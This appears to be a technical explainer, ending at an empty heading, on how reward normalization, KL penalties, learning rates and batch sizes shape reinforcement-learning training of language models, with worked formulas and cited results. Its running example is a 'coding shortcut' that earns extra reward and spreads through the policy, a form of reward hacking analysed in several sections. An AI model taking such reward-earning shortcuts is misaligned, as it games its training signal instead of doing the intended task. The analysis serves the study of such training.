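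A reward model's score combines the quality of a response with some error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as f + e, where f is the true quality and e is noise with variance τ². The variance of a group's rewards is then about Var(f) + τ², and dividing by the standard deviation scales the total to 1 for every prompt. Noise makes up this share of it:

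τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers to one prompt varies with a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in their rewards. If the answers to another prompt are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80%. Dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards gives the second prompt as much influence on training as the first. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages are about a ninth as large as the first's, so these mostly noisy advantages have little effect.

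To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Removing the division from GRPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative writing prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, with error margins that just overlap. Two versions with an added diversity reward also improved on AlpacaEval without the division, but one of them lost 0.9 points on Arena-Hard. The division made little difference in mathematics with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

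*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also omits the division when it trains four models on graded scores for writing and instruction following.

### When the division helps

The argument for keeping the division starts from how a prompt's pass rate p responds to training. Plotted against its log-odds, p follows an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p). The curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, is at most p(1 − p) in size. Both are small near 0% and 100%, so the curve there is almost flat and almost straight. A standard optimization rule makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature, because a long step overshoots only where the slope changes quickly.

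*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves a version of this for its simplified policy. The curvature of a prompt's average reward near the current weights is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, the quantity GRPO divides by. Faster convergence is guaranteed if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and a modified form of GRPO, this average fell to about 0.19.

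The proof also assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model supported this at the start of training, but the gradients of different prompts became more aligned or opposed as training continued.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation improved accuracy by an amount that depended on how much pass rates differed between prompts. On grade-school mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO performed about the same with and without the division for the first 100 iterations, when the prompts that produced a signal had similar pass rates. By iteration 300, accuracy with the division was higher by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. The 7-billion-parameter experiments that showed no significant difference used problems the model could mostly solve already. On harder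 problems, accuracy was again higher with the division, though only in a single run.

These results are compatible with the findings on noise. The curvature argument holds only if a small standard deviation means that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. With a reward model, a small standard deviation can also mean that the answers are equally good, and then there is no reason to take a longer step.

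Liu and colleagues tested dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, with the batch's mean as the baseline. Removing the division improved accuracy and stability on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. Because all prompts in a batch share one standard deviation, this experiment shows the effect of the advantages' overall size, not of the weighting between prompts.

### Remedies

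The table compares the methods for dealing with tiny differences by the advantage each gives the shortest answer in the group of four correct answers. Methods that need a batch standard deviation use 0.4, and GDPO uses the penalty as the weight on length.

| Method | Penalty of 0.001 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 0.004 | 0.38 |
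| Discarding unanimous groups (DAPO) | No update | No update |
| Normalizing each reward separately (GDPO) | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
| Ranks (GOPO) | 2 | 2 |

Not dividing by each group's standard deviation restores the coefficient, so groups whose rewards are noisy and nearly equal have little influence. It also removes the separate step size for each prompt, and the overall scale of the rewards can matter again to the extent that Adam doesn't cancel it. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also restores the coefficient, but still cancels any factor common to all rewards.

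DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With a pure pass-or-fail reward, the discarded groups would have zero advantages anyway. With a length penalty, discarding them ensures that length is never the only source of reward differences in a group, but it also removes the pressure to be brief on problems the model solves every time, where shorter answers seem least risky. Groups with seven correct answers out of eight remain, and dividing by their standard deviation of about 0.33 still triples differences in the length penalty.

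Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO for this reason. With the smaller penalty, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy DAPO reached in 50. With the larger penalty, GRPO needed 600 steps to produce responses as short as DAPO's at step 50. They attribute DAPO's speed to its separate penalty for overlong responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes correctness and length separately within the group, adds the results with chosen weights, and then normalizes the sum over the batch. In an all-correct group, correctness contributes zero and length contributes its weight times the usual ±1.34 and ±0.45, so the weight still controls how much length counts. But normalizing within the group still enlarges small differences in a single reward. Answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens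 would get the same length advantages as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach, standardizing quality and diversity separately before adding them. Adding reached a length-adjusted win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.2% for multiplying the two scores, and the two approaches performed about equally on the other main tests. The researchers chose multiplication because it doesn't require setting a weight.

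*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces each answer's score with its rank in the group. It argues that reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so their ordering is more reliable than the size of their scores. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are spaced evenly between them, so an outlier can't dominate the group. But in a group of eight, adjacent answers are always 0.57 apart, even if their scores differ by a millionth, so ranking helps with small differences only if the reward model orders the answers correctly.

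When used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. At that point, a language model acting as judge preferred its summaries to those of the fully trained GRPO model 52% of the time. Ranking also makes the advantages larger, with an average square of 1.7 instead of 1 in groups of eight, so a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient becomes relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues report that the KL divergence rose more steeply under GOPO, so some of its speed may come from stronger optimization rather than better information about which answers are good.

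## When does the size of the reward still matter?

The size of the reward matters when the training objective includes another term that does not scale with it, usually a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β. Cutting every reward to a tenth then makes the penalty ten times larger relative to the reward, so the best policy lies closer to the reference model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

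Let q be the reference model, p the policy and r(y) the reward for response y. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

J(p) = average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p ‖ q)

To find the best p, define a new distribution

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(p\*(y) / q(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J makes q cancel:

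J(p) = β × log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*)

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p\*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and credits the result to Levine (2018).

The reward appears in p\* only in the exponent, as r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Multiplying both the rewards and β by c leaves p\* unchanged.

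Suppose β = 0.1 and the model initially uses the coding shortcut 1% of the time. If the shortcut earns one extra point of reward, the best policy uses it 99.6% of the time. Cutting the extra reward to 0.1 lowers that to 2.7%. Raising β to 1 and keeping the extra reward at one point has exactly the same effect.

### Five cases

Whether a real run behaves this way depends on where the method applies the penalty, whether it divides by a standard deviation, and which optimizer it uses.

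| Setup | Effect of multiplying every reward by c |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss, normalized advantages (GRPO) | None |
| Penalty inside the reward, before normalization (REINFORCE++) | Same as dividing β by c |
| Penalty, no division by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO with a penalty) | Same as dividing β by c; with SGD, the steps also become c times as large |
| No penalty, no division, Adam | Almost none |
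| No penalty, no division, SGD | Same as multiplying the learning rate by c |

GRPO normally keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. The factor c cancels in the advantages before the penalty is added, so an engineer who wants to keep the policy closer to the reference model has to raise β.

REINFORCE++ combines the two earlier. Hu and colleagues start from the reward and subtract β times the sum of log(p/q) over the current token and all later ones. Only then do they normalize over the batch. If k is that sum, scaling the reward gives

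c × r − β × k = c × (r − (β/c) × k)

Normalization removes the c outside the bracket but leaves the β/c inside it. Only the ratio of reward to β counts.

Without division by the standard deviation, the gradient is again c times a bracket that contains β/c. Adam cancels most of the outer factor c, so the main remaining effect is the change from β to β/c. With SGD, the outer factor also scales the update.

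Without a penalty, only the outer factor remains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models idealized training in which the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies. After training time τ, each strategy's probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(τ × f/β), where f is the strategy's average success rate and 1/β sets the speed. Reward size and training time enter as a product, so halving the rewards and training for twice as long leads to the same policy. SGD with small steps has the same property. Dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly changes how fast the policy moves along approximately the same path.

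*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these setups on small language models that play text puzzles. The models had to learn to switch to another tool after the familiar one failed repeatedly. The paper counts how many groups had to contain a winning switch before half of the runs learned to do this. It took about 35 groups with AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step), no KL penalty, and advantages that were not divided by the standard deviation. Plain SGD took two to three times as many, and so did a lower learning rate. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 took about one and a half times as many, as did dividing by the standard deviation, but doing both took about as many as doing neither. This may be because the division gives a rare success a larger advantage, which makes the fixed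 penalty weaker by comparison.

The belief that reward size matters comes partly from older methods outside these five cases. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards for DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. DDPG trains one network to predict future reward and trains the policy to maximize that prediction, so the scale of the rewards affects how well the prediction network learns. Rescaling often had a large effect, but the best factor differed between tasks. In one task, the robot failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01.

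### Where the penalty enters

A training run can set β above zero and still have no effective KL penalty. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence from one sampled response is log(p(y) / q(y)). If software puts this estimate in the loss and differentiates it, the gradient is ∇ log p(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. The term then adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model.

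Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested this on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at three of the four values. Training was stable when they subtracted the same estimate from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. It was also stable with GRPO's usual loss term, which uses a different estimate, q/p − 1 − log(q/p). With Qwen2.5-7B and β = 0.05, putting the simple estimate in the reward beat GRPO's loss term by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

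In both stable setups, a lower β gave higher accuracy. Correct answers earned a reward of 1, and the advantages were not divided by a standard deviation. With the penalty in the reward, the sweep over β therefore also gives evidence about reward size, because a reward of 0.1 with β = 0.1 has the same best policy as a reward of 1 with β = 1.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also put a penalty inside the reward, but all three Qwen3 models they trained, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, collapsed. This is probably because they divided the combined reward by each group's standard deviation, whereas Hu and colleagues divided by the batch's standard deviation and Shah and colleagues did not divide at all.

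When every answer in a group is correct, the penalized rewards differ only in the KL term. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales these differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small β is, as it does with a small length penalty. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation usually leaves them small.

The problem also affects the end of training. At the best policy p\*, the penalized reward r − β × log(p/q) is the same for every response. As the policy approaches p\*, the differences within each group shrink, but the division keeps scaling them back up, so the updates don't get smaller.

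Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the quantity GRPO maximizes. With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient of the pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is the slope of 2 × arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximizes that function instead of p. The same function also distorts a penalty added before the division. They therefore compute the advantages from the original rewards and subtract the penalty afterwards, which makes the size of the reward irrelevant again.

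Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.9% of the problems from the 2024 AIME at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with the usual penalty in the loss. At 4 billion parameters, the usual penalty did better, with 46.5% compared with 41.1% for their method.

### Where GRPO with a penalty ends up

Normalizing the advantages changes the end point as well as removing the reward scale from it. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the condition that a policy has to satisfy when GRPO, with its usual loss term, stops changing it. For large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, the condition reduces to

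p − q = √(p(1 − p)) / β

where q is the pass rate of the reference model and p that of the trained policy. The table applies this to the shortcut, assuming that it earns the reward and everything else earns zero. It compares GRPO with a method that uses raw rewards and the exact KL penalty.

| β | Raw reward of 1 | Raw reward of 0.1 | GRPO, any reward size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 51% |
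| 0.22 | 49% | 1.6% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 99.0% |

A β of 1 nearly stops the shortcut from spreading when the reward is a raw point, but under GRPO the shortcut still spreads to more than half of the rollouts. An engineer therefore can't assume that a β chosen for one training setup will have the same effect in another.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) considers a different idealization, where training fully solves the penalized problem before recomputing the advantages. Each round adds 1/(β × √(p(1 − p))) to the reference model's log-odds of passing, ignoring the small constant ε. With β = 1, the first round raises the shortcut's rate from 1% to 99.6%, because the advantages of a rare success and a common failure differ by about 10. In this analysis, a pass rate of 100% is almost always a possible resting point. Such a jump is unlikely in real training, which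 takes many small steps, but the calculation shows how much normalization can strengthen optimization toward a rare rewarded behavior.

### How far away is the target?

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, calculate the distance between a policy and the target it would reach under a KL penalty, with the policy itself as the reference model. With normalized pass-or-fail rewards, they find that this distance is nearly the same for every prompt:

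KL(starting policy ‖ target) ≈ 1 / (2β²)

Because normalized rewards have a mean of zero, the divergence equals the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β). When β is large, the exponential is close to 1 + reward/β + reward²/(2β²). The middle term averages to zero. The average squared reward is the variance, which normalization sets to 1, so the divergence is about 1/(2β²).

With raw rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt with pass rate p has a reward variance of p(1 − p), and the distance to its target is about p(1 − p)/(2β²). That distance is about 25 times as large at a 50% pass rate as at a 1% pass rate. Multiplying the raw rewards by c multiplies the distance by c², but doesn't change it if the rewards are then normalized.

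The approximation holds only for large β. Evaluating the average without it gives these distances in nats for normalized rewards:

| β | Formula | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 95 | 9.3 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, which is already high for current reasoning runs, the distances differ by a factor of 95. Normalization then puts the target much farther away on prompts the policy rarely solves than on prompts it nearly always solves.

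The GRPO experiments in the same paper had no KL penalty, so they don't test the formula. Average accuracy over four science subjects and a tool-use task was 65.8% with division by the standard deviation and 64.6% without it, but accuracy in physics and materials science was higher without it.

### An experiment with reward size

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, define a sharpness factor

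κ = (higher reward − lower reward) / β

The best policy raises the log-odds of a better response against a worse one by this amount. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, was trained on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty.

| Reward gap | β | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

Validation accuracy plateaued much earlier and ended higher at higher κ. This appears to support the theory that larger rewards strengthen optimization when there is a penalty and no division.

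But even at the smallest κ, 200, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. All three targets are practically the same policy, one that never gives a wrong answer if it can give a right one. The differences between the runs must therefore come from how training approached the target.

The penalty could plausibly have slowed the run with κ = 200. There, a response with a log(p/q) of 20 has a penalty of 0.1 points, a tenth of the gap between right and wrong. In the other two runs, the penalty is only 0.02 points, against gaps of 2 and 5. It is hard to see why those two runs should differ much, since AdamW cancels most of the change in gradient size. Jia and colleagues used one training seed for each main configuration, so chance may explain part of the difference. They also note that the experiment can't separate the effects of the reward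 and β, because it changed both together.

Another of their experiments suggests that the penalty hardly matters when β is 0.001. Removing it from GRPO makes κ infinite, but average accuracy over five benchmarks rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, with gains on some and losses on others.

Jia and colleagues also measure sharpening directly, one update at a time. For each prompt they take the response with the highest advantage and the one with the lowest, and calculate

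κ_eff = change in log p(best response) − change in log p(worst response)

The paper then averages over prompts. If an update raises the log-probability of the best response by 0.3 and lowers that of the worst by 0.1, κ_eff is 0.4. Unlike κ, κ_eff depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and clipping. With a learning rate of zero, κ could still be 5,000, but κ_eff would be zero. The paper treats κ and κ_eff as interchangeable in the reward-size experiment. This is a weak point because κ describes a distant target, while κ_eff describes a single step.

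Reward budgeting, the method in the paper's title, splits one point among all the correct answers in a group. If k of eight answers are correct, each correct answer earns 1/k, so prompts that the policy often solves get smaller advantages. This raised GRPO's average accuracy by 6.7 percentage points with the KL penalty and by 5.4 without it. Since the gain hardly depended on the penalty, it probably came from giving more weight to harder prompts, a shift that Adam can't cancel, and not from bringing the target closer.

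### The comparison with pay

In ordinary work, a smaller bonus usually buys less effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of linear pay in a 1987 paper, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In the simplest version of their model, a worker chooses an effort e and produces e plus some luck. The employer pays a salary s plus a bonus b for each unit of output. Effort costs the worker k × e²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last. The worker's average payoff is

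s + b × e − k × e² / 2

An extra unit of effort brings in b and costs k × e. The worker stops where these are equal, at

e = b / k

Halving the bonus halves the effort. Changing the salary doesn't affect effort, just as adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages.

In a 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom extended the model to jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. A strong bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weak bonus or a flat salary can work better. The same reasoning seems to support shrinking a language model's rewards when they capture only part of what its developers want.

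A KL penalty with raw rewards reproduces the formula exactly. Let δ be the rise in a behavior's log-odds, p its current probability and r its extra reward. A small further rise in the log-odds adds r × p(1 − p) to the average reward and β × δ × p(1 − p) to the penalty, per unit of the rise. The common factor cancels, and the two are equal at

δ = r / β

The extra reward corresponds to the bonus, the rise in log-odds to effort, and β to k.

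An entropy bonus or a loss on pretraining data can also make the size of the reward matter if its coefficient stays fixed while the rewards shrink. A length penalty inside the reward can do so only if the engineer reduces the reward for correctness without changing the penalty. Multiplying the whole reward by c scales the length penalty too, so the balance between correctness and brevity stays the same. Under GRPO, even a fixed KL penalty in the loss doesn't make the size of the reward matter, because GRPO normalizes the rewards to a standard scale before the loss adds the penalty.

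The learning rate, ratio clipping and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves, but they don't add a penalty that trades off against the reward.

If k is zero in the pay model, any positive bonus is worth unlimited effort. Likewise, without a penalty or another fixed term that offsets the reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, whether they earn 1 point or 0.01. With Adam or normalized advantages, the size of the reward doesn't affect the speed of training either. The run is then like a worker on a fixed shift who works at full speed for any positive pay and uses the pay rates only to choose tasks. With plain SGD, smaller rewards slow training, but more steps make up for it.

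*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with and without a KL penalty on dialogue and programming, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the penalty, the reward and the divergence from the reference model soon leveled off. Without it, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly while the divergence shot up. The policy broke down before it reached the highest-scoring responses, where the theory predicts it would settle.

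## How do the learning rate and the number of updates set how far the model moves?

When no term in the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model, the distance the policy moves depends mainly on the size and number of its updates. A single update produces a KL divergence proportional to the square of the learning rate. Over a whole run, the divergence also depends on whether successive updates move the policy in the same direction.

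### One update

Let Δ be the change that an update makes to the weights. If the change is small, the KL divergence between the policies before and after it is

KL ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of s × sᵀ over the policy's own responses, where s = ∇ log p(y). Since s · Δ is approximately the change in a response's log-probability, the divergence is approximately half the average squared change in log-probability.

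*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives this by expanding the divergence in powers of Δ. The divergence has its minimum of zero at Δ = 0, so the constant and linear terms vanish and the quadratic term is the first that remains.

If the update is the learning rate η times a direction u, the divergence is ½ × η² × uᵀFu, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the divergence. With plain SGD, u is the gradient, which grows with the advantages. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses this to argue for shrinking very large advantages, which lowers an upper bound on the divergence of one update. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the learning rate alone largely determines how far the weights can move in one update.

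The same movement in the weights can still have very different effects on the policy. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of the coding shortcut, so that F is p(1 − p), where p is the shortcut's probability. Raising the log-odds by 0.01 then produces a divergence of about 5×10⁻⁷ nats when p is 1%, and about 25 times as much when p is 50%.

### Many updates

If T updates all point in the same direction, the total change is T × η × u and the divergence from the starting policy is

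KL ≈ ½ × T² × η² × uᵀFu

If all the updates point in the same direction, the model's divergence from its starting point grows with the square of the product of the learning rate and the number of updates, T. If they point in independent random directions, the products between different updates average to zero. Only the T terms in which an update is multiplied by itself remain, so the divergence grows in proportion to T. After 1,000 updates, aligned steps produce a million times the divergence of a single update, while random steps produce a thousand times as much.

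Real updates combine a shared direction with fresh noise from each batch. Let D be the value of uᵀFu for the shared part alone and N its average value for the noise. Then

KL ≈ ½ × η² × (T² × D + T × N)

Suppose N is 100 times D. Noise accounts for 99% of the divergence after one update. Noise and the shared direction contribute equally after 100 updates, and after 1,000 the shared direction contributes ten times as much. Individual updates can therefore look almost random while the model moves steadily in one direction over the run.

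Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which suggests that the shared direction dominates long runs. Measurements of the weights support this. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during training with automatically checked rewards. The line typically explained about 80% of the variance, compared with about 40% in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. A line fitted to a pure random walk explains about 44% on average, so the reinforcement learning runs had a steady direction. The log-probabilities of individual tokens moved almost as steadily. The pattern held in 13 setups, and also when the researchers replaced AdamW with plain SGD.

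Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, identified the single direction that captures most of each weight matrix's movement. Over 500 updates, the distance along that direction grew almost linearly, and a straight line explained more than 98% of the variance for most matrices. The same procedure would give about 96% for a random walk in very many dimensions, so the close fit is weaker evidence of steady movement than it appears. They also estimated the directions from the first 75 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and extended the lines without further training. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 67.8% at the point predicted for update 100 and 71.6% at the point for update 500, while real training reached 71.5%. This is stronger evidence, because extending a random walk in this way would not be expected to improve the model.

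The quadratic law also appears when the reference model is not frozen. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference. In its simplified analysis, when the penalty is weak, the divergence from this reference settles at a level proportional to (η / (1 − a))², where a is the share of the old average kept at each update. Since 1/(1 − a) is roughly the number of recent updates the average covers, this is the formula for aligned steps with T replaced by 1/(1 − a).

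For small changes, the reward rises in proportion to the distance the model moves, while the divergence rises with the square of that distance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses this to explain why, in its experiments, the reward model's score grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Under this relation, when the reward has made a tenth of its total gain, the divergence has reached only about 1% of its final value.

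A KL penalty can almost entirely stop the divergence from growing. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.15. In their standard setup, the divergence averaged 0.0041 over the first 1,000 steps and 0.0052 between steps 5,000 and 6,000. If it had grown linearly, the second figure would have been about eleven times the first.

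### The shortcut at a steady pace

Suppose each update raises the shortcut's log-odds by 0.01. Raising its probability from 1% to 50% requires an increase of 4.6 in log-odds, which takes about 460 updates. Another 460 bring the probability to 99%. At a tenth of the learning rate, each stage would take about 4,600 updates.

| Updates | Shortcut rate | KL from the start (nats) | Quadratic formula |
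|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| 460 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 920 | 99% | 4.5 | 0.42 |

The quadratic formula soon underestimates the KL divergence because it keeps F at its starting value, while p(1 − p) rises 25-fold by the time p reaches 50%. The table also shows why the KL divergence gives little early warning. After 100 updates, the log-odds have moved more than a fifth of the way to their value at p = 50%, but the divergence is less than 1% of its value at that point.

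A constant pace is a simplification. If the advantages are not divided by their standard deviation, the average gradient on the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), so plain SGD would move the log-odds 25 times more slowly at p = 1% than at p = 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces that factor to about 5, and Adam can reduce it further.

The policy also has to take the shortcut before training can reinforce it. If it does so in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one example. A batch of 128 prompts then has about ten such groups, but a batch of 8 prompts usually has none. Progress at low rates therefore depends partly on chance. In one setup of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters initially answered 0.23% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly, or about 0.6 correct responses per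 update. After 80 updates at the same learning rate, one run had reached 8.9% and another, with a different random seed, 1.3%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw an even sharper split when their small models had to learn a rare action. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules tested and 53 learned it for all nine.

### Fewer, larger steps

The divergence from the shared direction depends only on the learning rate η multiplied by the number of updates T, as in the shortcut example, but the divergence from the noise is proportional to T × η². Multiplying the learning rate by ten and dividing the number of updates by ten therefore leaves the shared direction's contribution unchanged but makes the noise's contribution ten times larger.

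A large step also relies on a gradient that may not hold for the whole distance. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one large step uses a single gradient throughout, while repeated small steps compute a new gradient at each point. In a valley where each small SGD step reduces the distance to the bottom by 10%, about a tenth of the distance remains after 22 steps. One step with a learning rate 22 times as large would overshoot the bottom and end up on the other side, 20% farther away than it started.

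Swapnil and colleagues use this difference to save computation. For each weight, they compare two trial updates on the same batch. They move the weight several steps ahead if the second movement is about as large as the first and in the same direction, and much less if the movement reverses. They then compute a fresh gradient at the new point and take one real step. Their method reached the same accuracy as ordinary training in fewer steps. Wei and colleagues' long extrapolation probably works for a related reason. A direction estimated from 75 updates contains much less noise than a single gradient. The same model scored 70.4% when extrapolated along a line between two raw checkpoints, compared with 71.6% along the filtered direction.

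In the learning rate comparison in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a higher learning rate did not fully substitute for more updates. With the standard prompt, a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ gave 52.6% accuracy after 80 updates. A rate of 3×10⁻⁵ reached a similar product of updates and learning rate (T × η) after about 27 updates, but its accuracy peaked at 47.8% at update 30 and fell to 37.2% by update 80.

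### Batch size

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B rollouts reduces its noise in proportion to 1/√B. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, a larger batch also means fewer updates. The change in learning rate that keeps progress per rollout the same depends on the optimizer.

With SGD, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, so the learning rate should double. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) explain in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that two steps on separate batches nearly equal one step on the combined batch at twice the learning rate, as long as noise dominates the gradient.

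Adam divides the gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. When noise dominates, that size falls as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the useful part of each step grows as √B. For a fixed amount of data, the number of updates falls as 1/B, so total progress is proportional to η/√B, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by √2 when the batch doubles therefore keeps total progress constant. It also keeps the noise's contribution to the divergence constant, since that is proportional to η²/B. Hilton and colleagues tested this rule on a set of video games, using a PPO-like algorithm and batch sizes that differed by a factor of up to 256. With the rule and some smaller adjustments, final scores were nearly the same across batch sizes, and adjusting the learning rate mattered most at every batch size.

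Li, Wang and colleagues tested the square-root rule on language models in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (August 2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and one update per batch. The table shows what each run needed to reach an average accuracy of 77% on two years of the AIME competition.

| Prompts per batch | Learning rate | Updates | Rollouts |
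|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.7×10⁻⁶ | 200 | 102,000 |
| 128 | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 120 | 123,000 |
| 256 | 1.4×10⁻⁶ | 60 | 123,000 |
| 512 | 2.0×10⁻⁶ | 30 | 123,000 |
| 1,024 | 2.8×10⁻⁶ | 15 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 4.0×10⁻⁶ | 12 | 197,000 |
| 4,096 | 5.7×10⁻⁶ | 6 | 197,000 |
| 256, rate not adjusted | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 100 | 205,000 |

From 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of rollouts. The rule failed at 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, where runs needed 60% more rollouts than with 128. Between 128 and 1,024 prompts, the number of updates times the learning rate (T × η) fell by about two thirds. The larger batches needed less total movement because less of each step was noise.

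The size of the gradients helps explain the failure. Up to a batch size B of 1,024 prompts, the gradient norm fell almost in proportion to 1/√B, as expected if the gradient is mostly noise. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, it fell by 18% instead of the 29% that this trend predicts. Noise no longer dominates at these sizes, so averaging over more prompts improves the gradient's direction only slightly. Runs of six or twelve updates also have few chances to recompute the gradient. Li and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate, and they note that tuning other settings might extend the range.

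With the learning rate unchanged, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts required 67% more rollouts. The square-root argument predicts 41% more, but the researchers measured accuracy only at intervals, so the observed figure is approximate.

The relevant batch size is the total number of rollouts, at least for groups of 8 and 16. Runs with 128 groups of 8 and 64 groups of 16 learned at about the same pace per rollout. Li and colleagues also trained a different model with PPO, using one response per prompt. In that experiment, the rule held from 256 to 2,048 responses per batch but failed at 4,096, a size that caused no problem in the GRPO experiment. The limit therefore depends on the model, the task and the algorithm.

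### Learning rates compared

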